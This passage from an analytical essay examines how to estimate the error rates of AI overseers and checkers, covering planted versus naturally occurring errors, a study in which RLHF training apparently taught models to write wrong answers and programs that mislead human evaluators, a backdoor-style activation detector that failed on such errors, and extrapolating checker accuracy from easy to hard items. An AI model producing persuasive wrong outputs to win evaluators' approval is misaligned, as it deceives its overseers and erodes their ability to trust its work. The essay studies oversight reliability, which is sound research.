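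These percentages aren't directly comparable, since the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and a critique can lead a reviewer to see a problem that isn't there. But they suggest that one reviewer misses some errors that the next would often miss too.

### What a collection of noticed errors leaves out

Suppose a model makes 60 obvious errors, which any reviewer has a 90% chance of catching, and 40 subtle ones, which any reviewer has a 10% chance of catching. One reviewer goes through all 100, and a designer builds a test from the errors that reviewer catches. A second, equally skilled reviewer then takes the test.

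| | Obvious | Subtle | Share the second reviewer misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 60 | 40 | 42% |
| Errors the first reviewer noticed (the test) | 54 | 4 | 16% |
| Errors the first reviewer missed | 6 | 36 | 79% |

The test gives a false acceptance rate of 16% when the true rate is 42%. Every error in the test is genuine and the answer key is perfect. The whole difference comes from testing one reviewer on errors that another reviewer of the same kind caught.

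The bias will be smaller if the way people discover the errors depends little on how easily reviewers could spot them. For example, a failed replication can expose a mistake that no one would have spotted by reading the paper.

Errors that people have already noticed can still be very hard for an AI overseer to find. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son et al., 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a listed error. The other models scored close to zero. These results are from the first half of 2025, so they are a poor guide to current models.

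The errors in SPOT all got into print, so they are presumably harder to notice than the ones that authors and referees catch before publication. But the benchmark can't include a flaw that nobody has noticed. This affects precision as well as recall, because if a model reports a real error that everyone else has missed, the report won't match the benchmark's list and will count as a false alarm.

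### Errors that survive training for approval

A model trained to win human approval may produce errors unlike both the ones people plant and the ones they notice. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. Bowkis and colleagues expected this kind of training to leave behind the errors reviewers miss.

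*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on people. Language models answered two-option questions about long passages, arguing for their answers, and wrote short programs. The researchers could identify wrong outputs without planting them or waiting for someone to notice, because they had answers from untimed human readers for the passages and an average of 34 tests per program. They gave 35 evaluators 3 minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with Python experience 10 minutes to judge each program. Evaluators didn't know whether the output came from before or after RLHF training.

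| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | False acceptance rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

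The models' actual correctness barely improved. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than they would have by flipping a coin.

The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Because the questions are the same, the 18-to-24-point increases come from how the wrong answers were written. A test designer who matched the difficulty of the questions would miss this effect.

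In a pilot study for the programming task, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers used two simple tests as a stand-in for human approval when training the model. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, some wrong programs passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote. The programs were also harder to read, so evaluators depended more on their tests. When the researchers instead trained a model directly on correctness, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

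Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that looks for signs of bad code in a model's internal activations. In earlier work, this kind of detector had scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, on a model trained to write flawed programs when it saw a trigger. It did little better than chance on the errors left by ordinary approval training. Anyone who had judged the detector by its score on the planted behaviour would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on errors that nobody had planted.

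### The dispute over the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how ordinary that training was. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they examined the code and found that it had cut the reading passages so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passages. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it may well learn to give convincing answers instead.

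They then reran one of the two reading setups with full passages, a newer base model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original setup. They attribute the original effect entirely to the missing information. However, when they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. This suggests the missing information was not the only cause, but they didn't separate the effects of the remaining changes.

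*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They defend the setup by arguing that truncation is common in popular training software, and that withholding the passage imitates a human judge who has no time to read it.

I would rely most on the programming result. The code also truncated about a third of the programming prompts, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense programs. But even the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the programming result.

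The critics didn't repeat the human study either. Its results are still good evidence that people can be much worse at catching one set of wrong answers than another on the same questions, but weaker evidence that a well-run training process would produce the harder set.

### Matching planted errors to natural ones

A defender of planted errors can reasonably reply that designers can make them as subtle as they like, then check that overseers miss them about as often as natural ones. The expert-written GPQA flaws show that planted errors needn't be easy to catch. But it is difficult to get the right natural errors for the comparison.

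Errors discovered later should come from the same tasks and the same model the overseer will judge, and the overseer should have the same time and tools for them as for planted errors. Most importantly, the method for finding these errors can't depend on what similar reviewers notice. The CriticGPT comparison doesn't meet this last condition because it compared inserted bugs with bugs a contractor had caught. It showed that the inserted bugs were harder, but leaves open how they compare with the bugs contractors missed.

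McAleese and colleagues came closer in a separate experiment on competition programming. They sampled many ChatGPT solutions to hard problems and used test suites to sort them into passes and failures. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution from a pair, without running the code. The contractors did worse on harder problems, and the AI critics gave no significant help. Errors collected this way would make a much better standard for judging planted bugs, because the test suite detects a failure whether or not a person would have.

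The comparison also needs a fair number of errors. If an overseer misses 20 of 50 natural errors, the estimated miss rate is 40%, give or take about 14 percentage points, so a 30% miss rate on planted errors would look compatible with it.

Planted errors that are as hard to catch as a model's own errors can become too easy by comparison when the model changes. Suppose a designer had calibrated planted bugs to the programs in Wen and colleagues' study before the model's approval training, when evaluators accepted about 30% of the wrong programs. After the training, evaluators accepted 48% of the wrong programs, but they would still have accepted about 30% of those with planted bugs. The designer would have to repeat the comparison whenever the model changed.

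The comparison is only possible where something other than the overseer can expose the natural errors, such as a test suite or a much more thorough check. These are the checkable cases in the selection formula. In the other cases, a designer can still plant errors and count how many the overseer misses, but has to assume that natural errors are no harder to see.

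## The same checker on solved and unsolved problems

Two research teams have tested an AI checker on problems with known answers, used it on unsolved problems, and then had people grade some of the answers it accepted. Both times, a much smaller share of the accepted answers was correct on the unsolved problems. This is consistent with known-answer tests overstating a checker's accuracy. But the share would also fall even if the checker's error rates stayed the same, because models get more of the unsolved problems wrong.

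### UQ's validator on an exam and on open questions

Nie and colleagues built UQ from 500 questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Each had gone unanswered for at least two years despite many views and votes. To screen AI models' answers, they compared about 40 validator designs on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions with known answers.

The main design uses OpenAI's o3 to run three checks on each answer. o3 first guesses which question the answer responds to and compares that guess with the real question. Then it looks for factual and logical errors, and finally it judges whether the answer is correct and complete. The design repeats each check three times and rejects the answer if any verdict is negative.

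On the exam, this pipeline had a precision of 31% and accepted 34% of the correct answers. These counts reproduce the published percentages:

| | Answer is correct | Answer is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline accepts | 22 | 49 | 71 |
| Pipeline rejects | 42 | 383 | 425 |
| Total | 64 | 432 | 496 |

The false acceptance rate is therefore 49 in 432, or 11.3%. (The pipeline's overall accuracy was 82%. It would have scored 87% by rejecting everything.)

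The researchers then ran the same pipeline on the unsolved questions. Eight models each answered all 500, and the pipeline accepted 193 of the 4,000 answers, covering 144 questions. By 22 September 2025, experts and some of the people who had asked the questions had checked 106 of the accepted answers, covering 91 questions. They found 11 correct answers, covering 10 questions, so the pipeline's precision was about 10% of the answers checked.

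Nie and colleagues note that the selection of those 106 answers leans towards wrong ones, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. The true precision may well be above 10%. But for it to match the exam's 31%, 49 of the 87 unchecked answers (56%) would have to be correct. That seems unlikely, so precision probably did fall.

Nie and colleagues had looked for this kind of problem in advance. They tried their validators on 30 more Stack Exchange questions, chosen by the same criteria, and accuracy looked about the same as on the exam. But scoring the validators required questions with known answers, so the trial showed only that performance carried over from one known-answer set to another.

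### Separating the base rate from the error rates

Suppose the pipeline's two error rates were the same on the unsolved questions as on the exam. About 13% of the exam answers were correct. If only 4% of the answers to the unsolved questions were correct, then

precision = (0.34 × 0.04) / (0.34 × 0.04 + 0.113 × 0.96) ≈ 11%.

So the drop in precision doesn't prove that the checker got worse. A base rate of 4% is quite believable for questions that nobody had answered in two years.

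However, the number of accepted answers rules out this explanation. A checker's overall acceptance rate is a weighted average of its acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, so it must lie between the two. At the exam's rates, the pipeline would accept at least 11.3% of any large batch of answers, however many of them were correct. It accepted only 4.8% of the answers to the unsolved questions, so at least one of those two rates must have changed.

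The false acceptance rate was almost certainly lower on the unsolved questions than on the exam. If it had stayed at 11.3%, the 193 accepted answers would mean that at most about 1,700 answers were wrong, and the other 2,300 would have to be correct. If nearly all the answers were wrong, the rate was at most about 5%, less than half the exam figure. A change in the models writing the answers doesn't explain the drop. Four models (o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) wrote answers for both the exam and the unsolved questions, and the pipeline accepted 100 of their 2,000 answers to the unsolved questions, also 5%.

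The known-answer test therefore overstated how often this overseer accepted wrong answers to unsolved questions. Even so, about nine in ten of the answers it accepted were wrong.

It is harder to say whether the pipeline got better or worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, because precision and the share of answers accepted give only two equations for three unknowns (the base rate and the pipeline's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers). The first three rows below assume that 10% precision holds for all 193 accepted answers, which makes 20 correct and 173 wrong.

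| Base rate | Share of correct answers accepted | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (40 of 4,000) | 50% | 4.4% |
| 4% (160 of 4,000) | 12.5% | 4.5% |
| 10% (400 of 4,000) | 5% | 4.8% |
| 13% (the exam) | 34% | 11.3% |

At a base rate of 1%, the pipeline is about 11 times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one, compared with 3 times on the exam. At 10%, it accepts correct and wrong answers at nearly the same rate. All three rows fit the results on the unsolved questions equally well.

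Choosing between them requires grading rejected answers too. Nie and colleagues did this on a small scale. Reviewers judged four models' answers to 25 of the unsolved questions and found one correct answer among the 100. The pipeline had accepted that answer and two wrong ones. This favours the 1% row, but one correct answer is far too few to estimate an acceptance rate. The reviewers were also rating the pipeline's reasoning, which may have influenced their verdicts.

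Models often cited references that don't exist, and the pipeline, which wasn't built to browse the web, failed to catch them in the accepted answers. Exam answers probably depend on citations less often, so an exam score would be a poor measure of this kind of mistake.

o3 is now well behind the best available models, so these error rates are out of date. With newer checkers, there are still three unknowns and only two equations.

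### Aletheia on the Erdős problems

In Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, Aletheia, one part writes a solution, a checker called the verifier examines it, and a third part revises it. The cycle repeats until the verifier approves a solution or the system reaches a preset limit. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running Aletheia on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all marked "open" in an online database.

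The system returned 212 solutions as potentially correct. Human mathematicians found 12 too ambiguous to grade and sorted the other 200 as follows:

| Grade | Solutions | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, and an answer to the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Most first-round graders were not experts in the relevant areas and were trying to narrow the pool quickly, so the 137 may include some sound solutions.

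Aletheia did far better on problems with known answers. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, report that it scored 93% on 30 olympiad-level problems. It returned solutions to 29 of them, with an accuracy of 96%. On an internal set of PhD-level exercises, it returned solutions to fewer than 60%, and more than 82% of those were right. (The Erdős run used a somewhat different version of the underlying model, so this isn't exactly the same checker.)

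Even if every technically correct solution counts, precision was 96% on the olympiad problems and 31.5% on the Erdős problems. But the olympiad set produced too few errors to estimate how often the verifier passes wrong solutions. Aletheia lost only about two problems' worth of marks, one of them for a problem where it returned nothing, so the verifier let through only about one problem's worth of mistakes.

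The PhD-level exercises are more informative. Suppose Aletheia returned solutions to 60% of them and got 82% of those right. Out of 1,000 exercises, it would return 492 correct solutions and 108 wrong ones, and return nothing for the other 400. If all its unreturned attempts were wrong, it would have returned wrong solutions to 108 of the 508 exercises it failed to solve, or 21%.

Excluding the ambiguous ones leaves 688 Erdős problems. Aletheia returned technically correct solutions to 63 of them and wrong solutions to 137 of the other 625, or 22%.

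These rates are nearly identical, even though precision fell from 82% to 31.5%. Precision fell almost entirely because the base rate was lower. Aletheia solved about half of the exercises but less than a tenth of the Erdős problems. The true rate on the exercises may be somewhat lower than 21%, because the researchers gave 60% and 82% only as limits. Still, the verifier could have produced these results without being much worse on open problems.

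Both figures are rates per problem, and the verifier may judge several drafts for each problem. Whenever it rejects a wrong draft, it may get another wrong one. If it passes 5% of wrong drafts and sees five on a problem, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. This loop can therefore return more wrong solutions on hard problems even if the verifier judges each draft just as reliably.

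The human mathematicians graded only solutions that Aletheia returned, so no one knows how often the verifier rejected a correct solution to an Erdős problem.

Precision needn't be this low on research mathematics. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released ten questions that had come up in their own research. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia solved six of them according to a majority of the expert assessors, who disagreed about one. Even if Aletheia submitted solutions to all ten, 60% were correct, nearly twice the share on the Erdős problems. But it was running on a newer model, and ten questions is a small sample.

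### Correct solutions to the wrong problem

Base rates don't explain the 50 solutions that were technically correct but missed the intended problem. Most often, Aletheia had chosen a valid but unintended meaning of a technical term, because the researchers hadn't given it the database's conventions. In one case, the database had accurately copied a problem that Erdős had worded incorrectly in a paper, and Aletheia correctly solved the problem as written.

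A verifier that compares each solution with the written problem would be right to pass all 50. Its precision was 31.5% if its job is to judge whether an argument is valid, but only 6.5% if its job is to judge whether someone has settled Erdős's question. Competition organisers usually make sure that the wording of a problem matches their intent, so a test built from competition problems will rarely measure this difference.

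Even a machine-checked proof may not address the intended problem, as Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, point out.

The experts also had trouble deciding which solutions were new. They had once counted nine novel solutions by Aletheia, but published five in January 2026 after finding earlier work. By March the team listed four, the same number as in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). So even an answer key that experts write afterwards can change as they learn more, at least when it includes a judgement about novelty.

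### Changes in error rates on harder proofs

The harmonic mean that Pandit and colleagues used as a score doesn't depend on the base rate of flawed solutions. Adding more flawed solutions to their test changes the expected score only if the new ones are easier or harder to judge.

Hard2Verify compares verifiers on its own benchmark and an older one, ProcessBench. At finding the first error in a solution, Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 on ProcessBench and 2.5 on Hard2Verify. The score is the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on flawed ones, so a score of 58 requires at least 41% on each. On Hard2Verify, the model's published scores imply accuracies of about 98% and 1%. The 1% must be its accuracy on flawed solutions, since the weaker verifiers marked nearly every step as correct. Llama's accuracy on flawed solutions therefore fell from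 at least 41% to about 1%, and this drop was not caused by a difference in the base rate of flawed solutions.

Llama did better when it only had to judge whether a whole solution was correct, but the same calculation gives a false acceptance rate of about 84%.

Harder mathematics and stronger solution writers are only two of the possible causes. About 79% of the items in Hard2Verify are open-ended, compared with 10% in ProcessBench. Its marking is also strict. A step counts as wrong if it relies on an earlier mistake or lacks enough justification, so some of the errors that verifiers missed were gaps in an argument. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only a single input. The human graders marked the step wrong, but a fairly strong open verifier accepted it.

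GPT-5's average dropped from about 90% on whole answers to 71% when it had to identify the first error. An overseer can correctly reject a flawed proof because it objects to a valid step, and a test that scores only the verdict will count that as correct. On another proof, the same overseer might miss the real flaw, find nothing else to object to, and accept the proof.

Stricter checking can cause the opposite problem. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a checking agent that failed in three runs to validate a sound proof by Aletheia. The proof relied on a convention that mathematicians would take for granted. The researchers then gave the agent the missing assumption and a sketch of a reference solution, but it still raised two possible flaws. It raised one of them because a web search had returned a different form of a series expansion,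 and it recognised that this one was a false alarm. A single proof can't provide an error rate, but nobody would have a reference solution to give the agent for a frontier item.

### Disagreement between judges

Counting how often two overseers disagree on the same items doesn't require knowing the answers. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, exactly one of them is wrong. So if they disagree more in real use than in testing, that is a sign that the test items were easier.

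Aggarwal and Hu (2026) provide the figures for such a comparison in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*. They asked two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, whether the hidden tests in coding benchmarks would reject some correct fixes. OpenAI found this fault in many SWE-bench Verified tasks. Each model rated every task from 1 (fine) to 4 (significantly too strict), and a rating of 3 or 4 counted as a flag.

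The researchers first tested the judges on tasks with clear labels. For some of the faulty tasks, all three human annotators had said that the tests might reject valid solutions. Other researchers had later repaired the rest. To count as fine, a task needed approval from all three annotators, and at least 90% of the top 30 coding systems had to have solved it, with fixes that differed from one another.

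Both judges flagged 89% of the faulty tasks and 4% of the fine ones. Among the faulty tasks, they flagged 97% of those on which the annotators were unanimous but only 78% of the repaired ones. Aggarwal and Hu attribute the lower rate to longer task descriptions, which mention more of the details that the tests check. Whatever the reason, a validation set containing only the unanimous cases would have made the judges look better.

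The researchers then ran the judges on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified:

| | Labelled tasks (206) | All of SWE-bench Verified (500) |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges flag | 104 (50%) | 117 (23%) |
| Only one judge flags | 18 (9%) | 87 (17%) |
| Ratings differ by 2 or more | 13 (6%) | 57 (11%) |
| Kappa | 0.82 | 0.61 |

*Kappa* measures how much more often two judges agree than they would by chance:

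κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

On the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, kappa was 0.62 and the ratings differed by 2 or more on 10%.

This could mean that the labelled tasks were easier, but the base rate affects this comparison too. Chance agreement depends on how many tasks each judge flags, so kappa can change when the share of faulty tasks changes. The two judges also disagreed more often about fine tasks (13 of 94) than about faulty ones (5 of 112), and the full benchmark has a larger share of fine tasks.

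If the judges behaved on the full benchmark as they did on the labelled tasks, about 113 of the 500 tasks would have to be faulty to produce 117 joint flags. They would then disagree on about 59 tasks, and kappa would be about 0.72. So the change in mix can explain roughly half the fall in kappa, but it leaves 28 of the 87 disagreements unexplained.

The true gap is probably wider. The full benchmark includes 157 tasks that Aggarwal and Hu had selected as clearly fine, some for developing the judges' instructions and some for the final test. If the judges gave those tasks the same verdicts both times, 22 of the 87 disagreements were on those tasks. That leaves 65 disagreements on the remaining 343 tasks, or 19%, compared with the roughly 11% that the same calculation predicts. This is decent evidence that the labelled tasks were easier to judge than the rest, although a prediction based on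 a couple of hundred tasks is imprecise.

Disagreement has two other limits as a warning sign. A split verdict needn't mean that either judge made a mistake, since some tasks may have no clear right answer. For example, people can reasonably disagree about whether a test is slightly too strict. Judges can also make the same mistake. On the labelled tasks, both judges missed the same 7 faulty ones and wrongly flagged the same 4 fine ones. Comparing their verdicts without the labels would not have revealed these 11 errors.

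Aggarwal and Hu also checked the flags by running code. They had a model loosen the requirements that seemed too strict, then retested fixes that had previously failed. On tasks both judges had flagged, 61% of these fixes passed. As a control, they had the model loosen a requirement on tasks neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the fixes passed. The difference supports the flags, though a fix that passes a looser test may still be wrong. The comparison leaves out the 87 tasks on which the judges disagreed, because the researchers had used those to develop the loosening instructions.

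## Extrapolating accuracy from easy items to hard ones

Evaluators who have answers only for easier cases can still try to predict how an overseer will do on harder ones. They place all the items on a difficulty scale, fit a curve to the overseer's error rate on the labelled items, and extend the curve to the difficulty of the harder items. This is better than quoting the average test score because it lets the predicted error rate rise with difficulty. But the prediction depends on the choice of curve and scale, and the labelled items often don't provide enough evidence to make either choice.

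### The logistic curve

The usual tool for this is *item response theory*, a family of statistical models from educational testing. These models estimate the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions from the same table of right and wrong answers. The simplest is the Rasch model of 1960. It gives each respondent an ability θ and each item a difficulty *b*, both on one scale, and sets

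P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*)).

An overseer whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of judging it correctly. The chance is 88% if the item is two units easier and 12% if it is two units harder. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the odds of an error by e (about 2.7).

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses models of this kind to study AI judges, and notes that extended versions can include other influences, such as a rater's severity. A strict overseer makes fewer false acceptances and more false rejections, so the two error rates should get separate curves, especially since difficulty may affect only one of them, as it did in Zhou and colleagues' results.

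In the basic Rasch model, the chance of success falls towards zero on very hard items. This suits open-ended questions, where someone with no idea will almost never give the right answer. But an overseer who only accepts or rejects can be right half the time by tossing a coin. Test designers account for this by adding a guessing parameter, which sets a minimum chance of success. If that minimum is 50%, the error rate levels off at 50% as items get harder.

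### Three curves through the same four points

Suppose an overseer's error rates are 2%, 4%, 8% and 15% on items at difficulty levels 1 to 4, and the frontier items are at level 7. Here is what three simple curves give when fitted to those four rates:

| Level | Observed error | Straight line | Logistic, capped at 50% | Logistic, uncapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.1% | 4.1% | 4.0% |
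| 3 | 8% | 9.4% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| 4 | 15% | 13.7% | 14.8% | 15.1% |
| 5 | unknown | 18% | 24% | 27% |
| 6 | unknown | 22% | 33% | 43% |
| 7 | unknown | 27% | 41% | 61% |

The straight line fits worst, but its largest error is only 1.4 percentage points. With 200 items per level, the observed rate at level 4 has a standard error of 2.5 points, so sampling error alone could explain errors of that size. The two logistic curves differ by less than a quarter of a point at every labelled level. Distinguishing them at those levels would take tens of thousands of labelled items per level, yet they differ by 20 points at level 7.

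We can't settle this from background knowledge either. The cap at 50%, which seems natural for a yes-or-no verdict, assumes that an overseer who can't judge a case guesses at random. Persuasive wrong answers can push people's accuracy below chance, as happened in one of Wen and colleagues' setups.

Even if the evaluators knew that the uncapped logistic was the right curve, they would have to estimate its slope from only 58 errors, the total that 200 items per level would produce. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate at level 7 would run from about a third to more than 80%.

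### The choice of difficulty scale

The levels in this example are only ranks, so the predictions depend on how the evaluators space them. Suppose items at the four levels take a specialist 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours to solve. A straight line against hours fits the four error rates to within 0.3 points, much better than the line against levels. If each further level doubles the time, level 7 corresponds to 64 hours, and the line predicts an error rate of 119%.

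Difficulty scales can also rank the same items differently. A twenty-page proof of routine calculations may take a referee a day to check but rarely cause a mistake. A half-page argument with an inconspicuous swap of "for every" and "there exists" may take ten minutes to check and mislead most readers. The long proof is harder if measured by solving time, and the short one if measured by failure rate. Experts could rate either one as harder.

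A difficulty scale that has little to do with the overseer's mistakes makes the extrapolation look reassuring. Suppose the evaluators sort the same 800 items by expert rating instead, and the error rates in the four groups are 7%, 7%, 7% and 8%. The average is still 7.25%, but a straight line now predicts an error rate of about 9% at level 7. The overseer has not changed, but sorting by a weakly related measure has spread the hard items across all four groups and flattened the curve.

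Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared seven measures of difficulty on four sets of questions, from primary-school science to university-level science and mathematics. Six of the measures came from people or from the text of the question:

- school grade
- expert rating
- the type of thinking required
- length of the question
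- length of the answer
- number of reasoning steps

The seventh used the probability that several smaller AI models gave to the right answer. Most of the measures correlated weakly with each other. On the school science questions, the correlation between the model-based measure and any of the human ones was at most 0.14, where 1 would mean an identical ordering and 0 no relationship. Yet a large model's accuracy fell on harder questions by every measure, so each of them captures something. (The researchers list solving time as one meaning of difficulty but did not measure it.)

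Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found the same disagreement on a larger scale. They collected the published results of more than 4,300 AI models on each of six question sets and used the Rasch model to estimate the difficulty of every question. The highest correlation between these estimates and any human measure of difficulty was 0.56, for answer length on a set of competition mathematics problems. On the same problems, the correlation with the number of reasoning steps was −0.08. One question in the hardest tenth of the school science set came from the third-grade curriculum and was about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. Two large models of the time got it wrong.

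Some of these correlations probably understate the agreement between people and models. The mathematics set, for example, contained only problems its creators had rated at the top difficulty level, and correlations tend to shrink when items cover a narrow range. But the grade-level results were also weak, and they were less affected by this problem.

The model-based scale predicted how other models would do. The order of the questions barely changed when Kordi and colleagues used a random quarter of the models, and two newer models not used in the fitting did steadily worse from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest. A scale like this may be the best available for an AI overseer, but it measures how hard a question is to answer, while an overseer has to judge someone else's answer.

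Difficulty estimates are also least reliable at the hard end, where the extrapolation starts. Kordi and colleagues tried a more flexible version of the Rasch model, in which an item can have a ceiling on anyone's chance of success. This version placed questions that no AI model had answered correctly near the middle of the difficulty scale, because a low ceiling explained those failures just as well as high difficulty. They chose the standard Rasch model partly to avoid this problem. But when everyone fails an item, the Rasch model has no finite best-fitting difficulty for it, so the item's position on the scale depends on the statistical assumptions that keep the estimate finite.

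Faulty answer keys can also make items look harder than they are, as in the SWE-Gym audit. Kordi and colleagues checked for this by reading samples of their hardest questions and found no systematic mislabelling. In a set of school-level word problems, five of the hardest questions had wrong labels, less than 4% of that group.

Finally, evaluators cannot use failure rates to place a frontier item on the scale, because counting failures requires knowing the right answer. They would have to rely on measures that need no answer key, such as expert ratings, expected solving time or length, and these often relate weakly to models' mistakes. They could predict an item's failure rate from its text, but they could only check those predictions on labelled items. In the example, "level 7" was given, but in practice the level is another estimate, and an error of one level moves the uncapped prediction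 from 61% to 43% or 76%.

### Training on easy items and testing on hard ones

Related research on *easy-to-hard generalization* measures how well a model performs on hard items after training on easy labelled ones. The results are relevant to AI overseers that developers train on cases people can label.

Hase and colleagues reported the most optimistic findings. They gave open models, mainly Llama-2 with up to 70 billion parameters, either easy or hard examples and tested them on hard questions. Some models saw up to ten examples in the prompt, while others went through light training on 160. The researchers then calculated

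supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none),

where each term is accuracy on the hard questions after easy examples, hard examples or no examples at all. If accuracy is 50% with no examples, 58% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, easy examples have recovered 80% of the gap.

The estimates were usually between 70% and 100%. Easy examples could even be better than hard ones if people mislabelled the hard ones twice as often. In a test on science and mathematics questions, this happened once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

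Many of these estimates are imprecise, however. The recovered share was 97% for college-level questions, plus or minus 59 percentage points, and 72% for trivia questions that combine several facts, plus or minus 93. Hard examples improved accuracy by only a few points in some of these tests, so a small chance difference in accuracy can change the recovered share a lot. The estimate for school science questions sorted by grade was much more precise, at 96% plus or minus 10.

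The share of the gap recovered also fell as the difference in difficulty grew. Using eighth-grade science questions as examples in the prompt recovered 74% of the gap on college questions, while using third-grade questions recovered 57%.

Kordi and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They divided each of their six question sets into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned seven models on one group at a time and tested each on the other nine. The gains were largest on groups of similar difficulty and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, sometimes until the model did worse than before training. On a broad set of professional and academic questions, a model trained on the easiest tenth did well on nearby groups, but its performance fell quickly from the middle of the difficulty scale upwards.

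These results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Hase and colleagues compared easy training with hard training, whereas Kordi and colleagues compared each kind of training with none. If neither kind helps much on a group of hard items, easy training may look nearly as good as hard training by the first comparison and useless by the second. The training methods also differed. Kordi and colleagues updated all the parameters of models already tuned to follow instructions, which can damage existing skills. When they first trained on the solutions supplied with the mathematics problems, every model's score dropped significantly, so they switched to solutions that models had written. A score can therefore fall below its starting point for reasons other than the difficulty gap. But both teams found that easy training helped less when the gap was large.

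*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) is closer to the overseer's situation because it trained evaluators as well as models that answer questions. The researchers trained the evaluators on mathematics problems at levels 1 to 3 of a five-level scale, then used them to help train models on harder problems. This could beat ordinary training on answers from all five levels, which shows that an evaluator trained on easy problems can provide a useful signal on hard ones. However, an evaluator can be useful in this way while still accepting many wrong solutions, as long as it tends to score better solutions higher.

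These studies of easy-to-hard generalization measure the improvement from training, whereas the fitted curve is supposed to predict an overseer's error rate, the share of verdicts it gets wrong. With ten randomly chosen examples in the prompt, the largest Llama-2 model answered 57% of Hase and colleagues' high-school and college questions correctly, compared with 48% without examples. Even if easy examples produced the same improvement, the model would still get about 43% of the questions wrong.

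Conversely, a model that gains nothing from training on easy items might already judge hard items well. Poor generalization also doesn't have to make extrapolation fail. If an overseer's accuracy falls in a regular way as items get harder, evaluators can predict its error rate even when that rate is very high. The generalization studies are best read as a warning that behaviour on easy items becomes a weaker guide to behaviour on harder ones as the gap in difficulty grows, and they used models several generations behind the current ones.

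### Changes other than difficulty

A difficulty curve accounts only for difficulty, but frontier items may differ from labelled ones in other ways. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested how such differences affect methods for getting accurate judgements from a model on tasks that people can't label. Some methods trained on easy labelled items, some used no labels, and some combined the two approaches.

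Some researchers argue that the usual test sets give overoptimistic results because they are unrealistically clean. The sets rarely contain a distracting feature that stands out more than the truth does, they balance true and false items, and every item has a definite answer. The researchers built sets without these advantages and found that no method was reliable on them.

In one test, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem. The researchers added a sentence saying that a professor favoured a particular answer, which was correct only half the time. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy, although the mathematics was no harder than before. In another test, the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly every method's judgements followed the statements' political leaning more closely than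 their accuracy.

They also mixed mathematical solutions with claims about political values, which have no objective answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the values. Every method that didn't use labels for the real task was roughly equally confident about both. This is especially concerning for frontier items because some may have no clear answer, and an overseer that doesn't notice this will still give confident verdicts.

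Training on easy items worked fairly well in one case. A simple classifier, trained on which of two numbers is larger, used a 70-billion-parameter model's internal activations to separate malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. Given one of each, it ranked the malicious sequence as more suspicious 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it did so 67% of the time.

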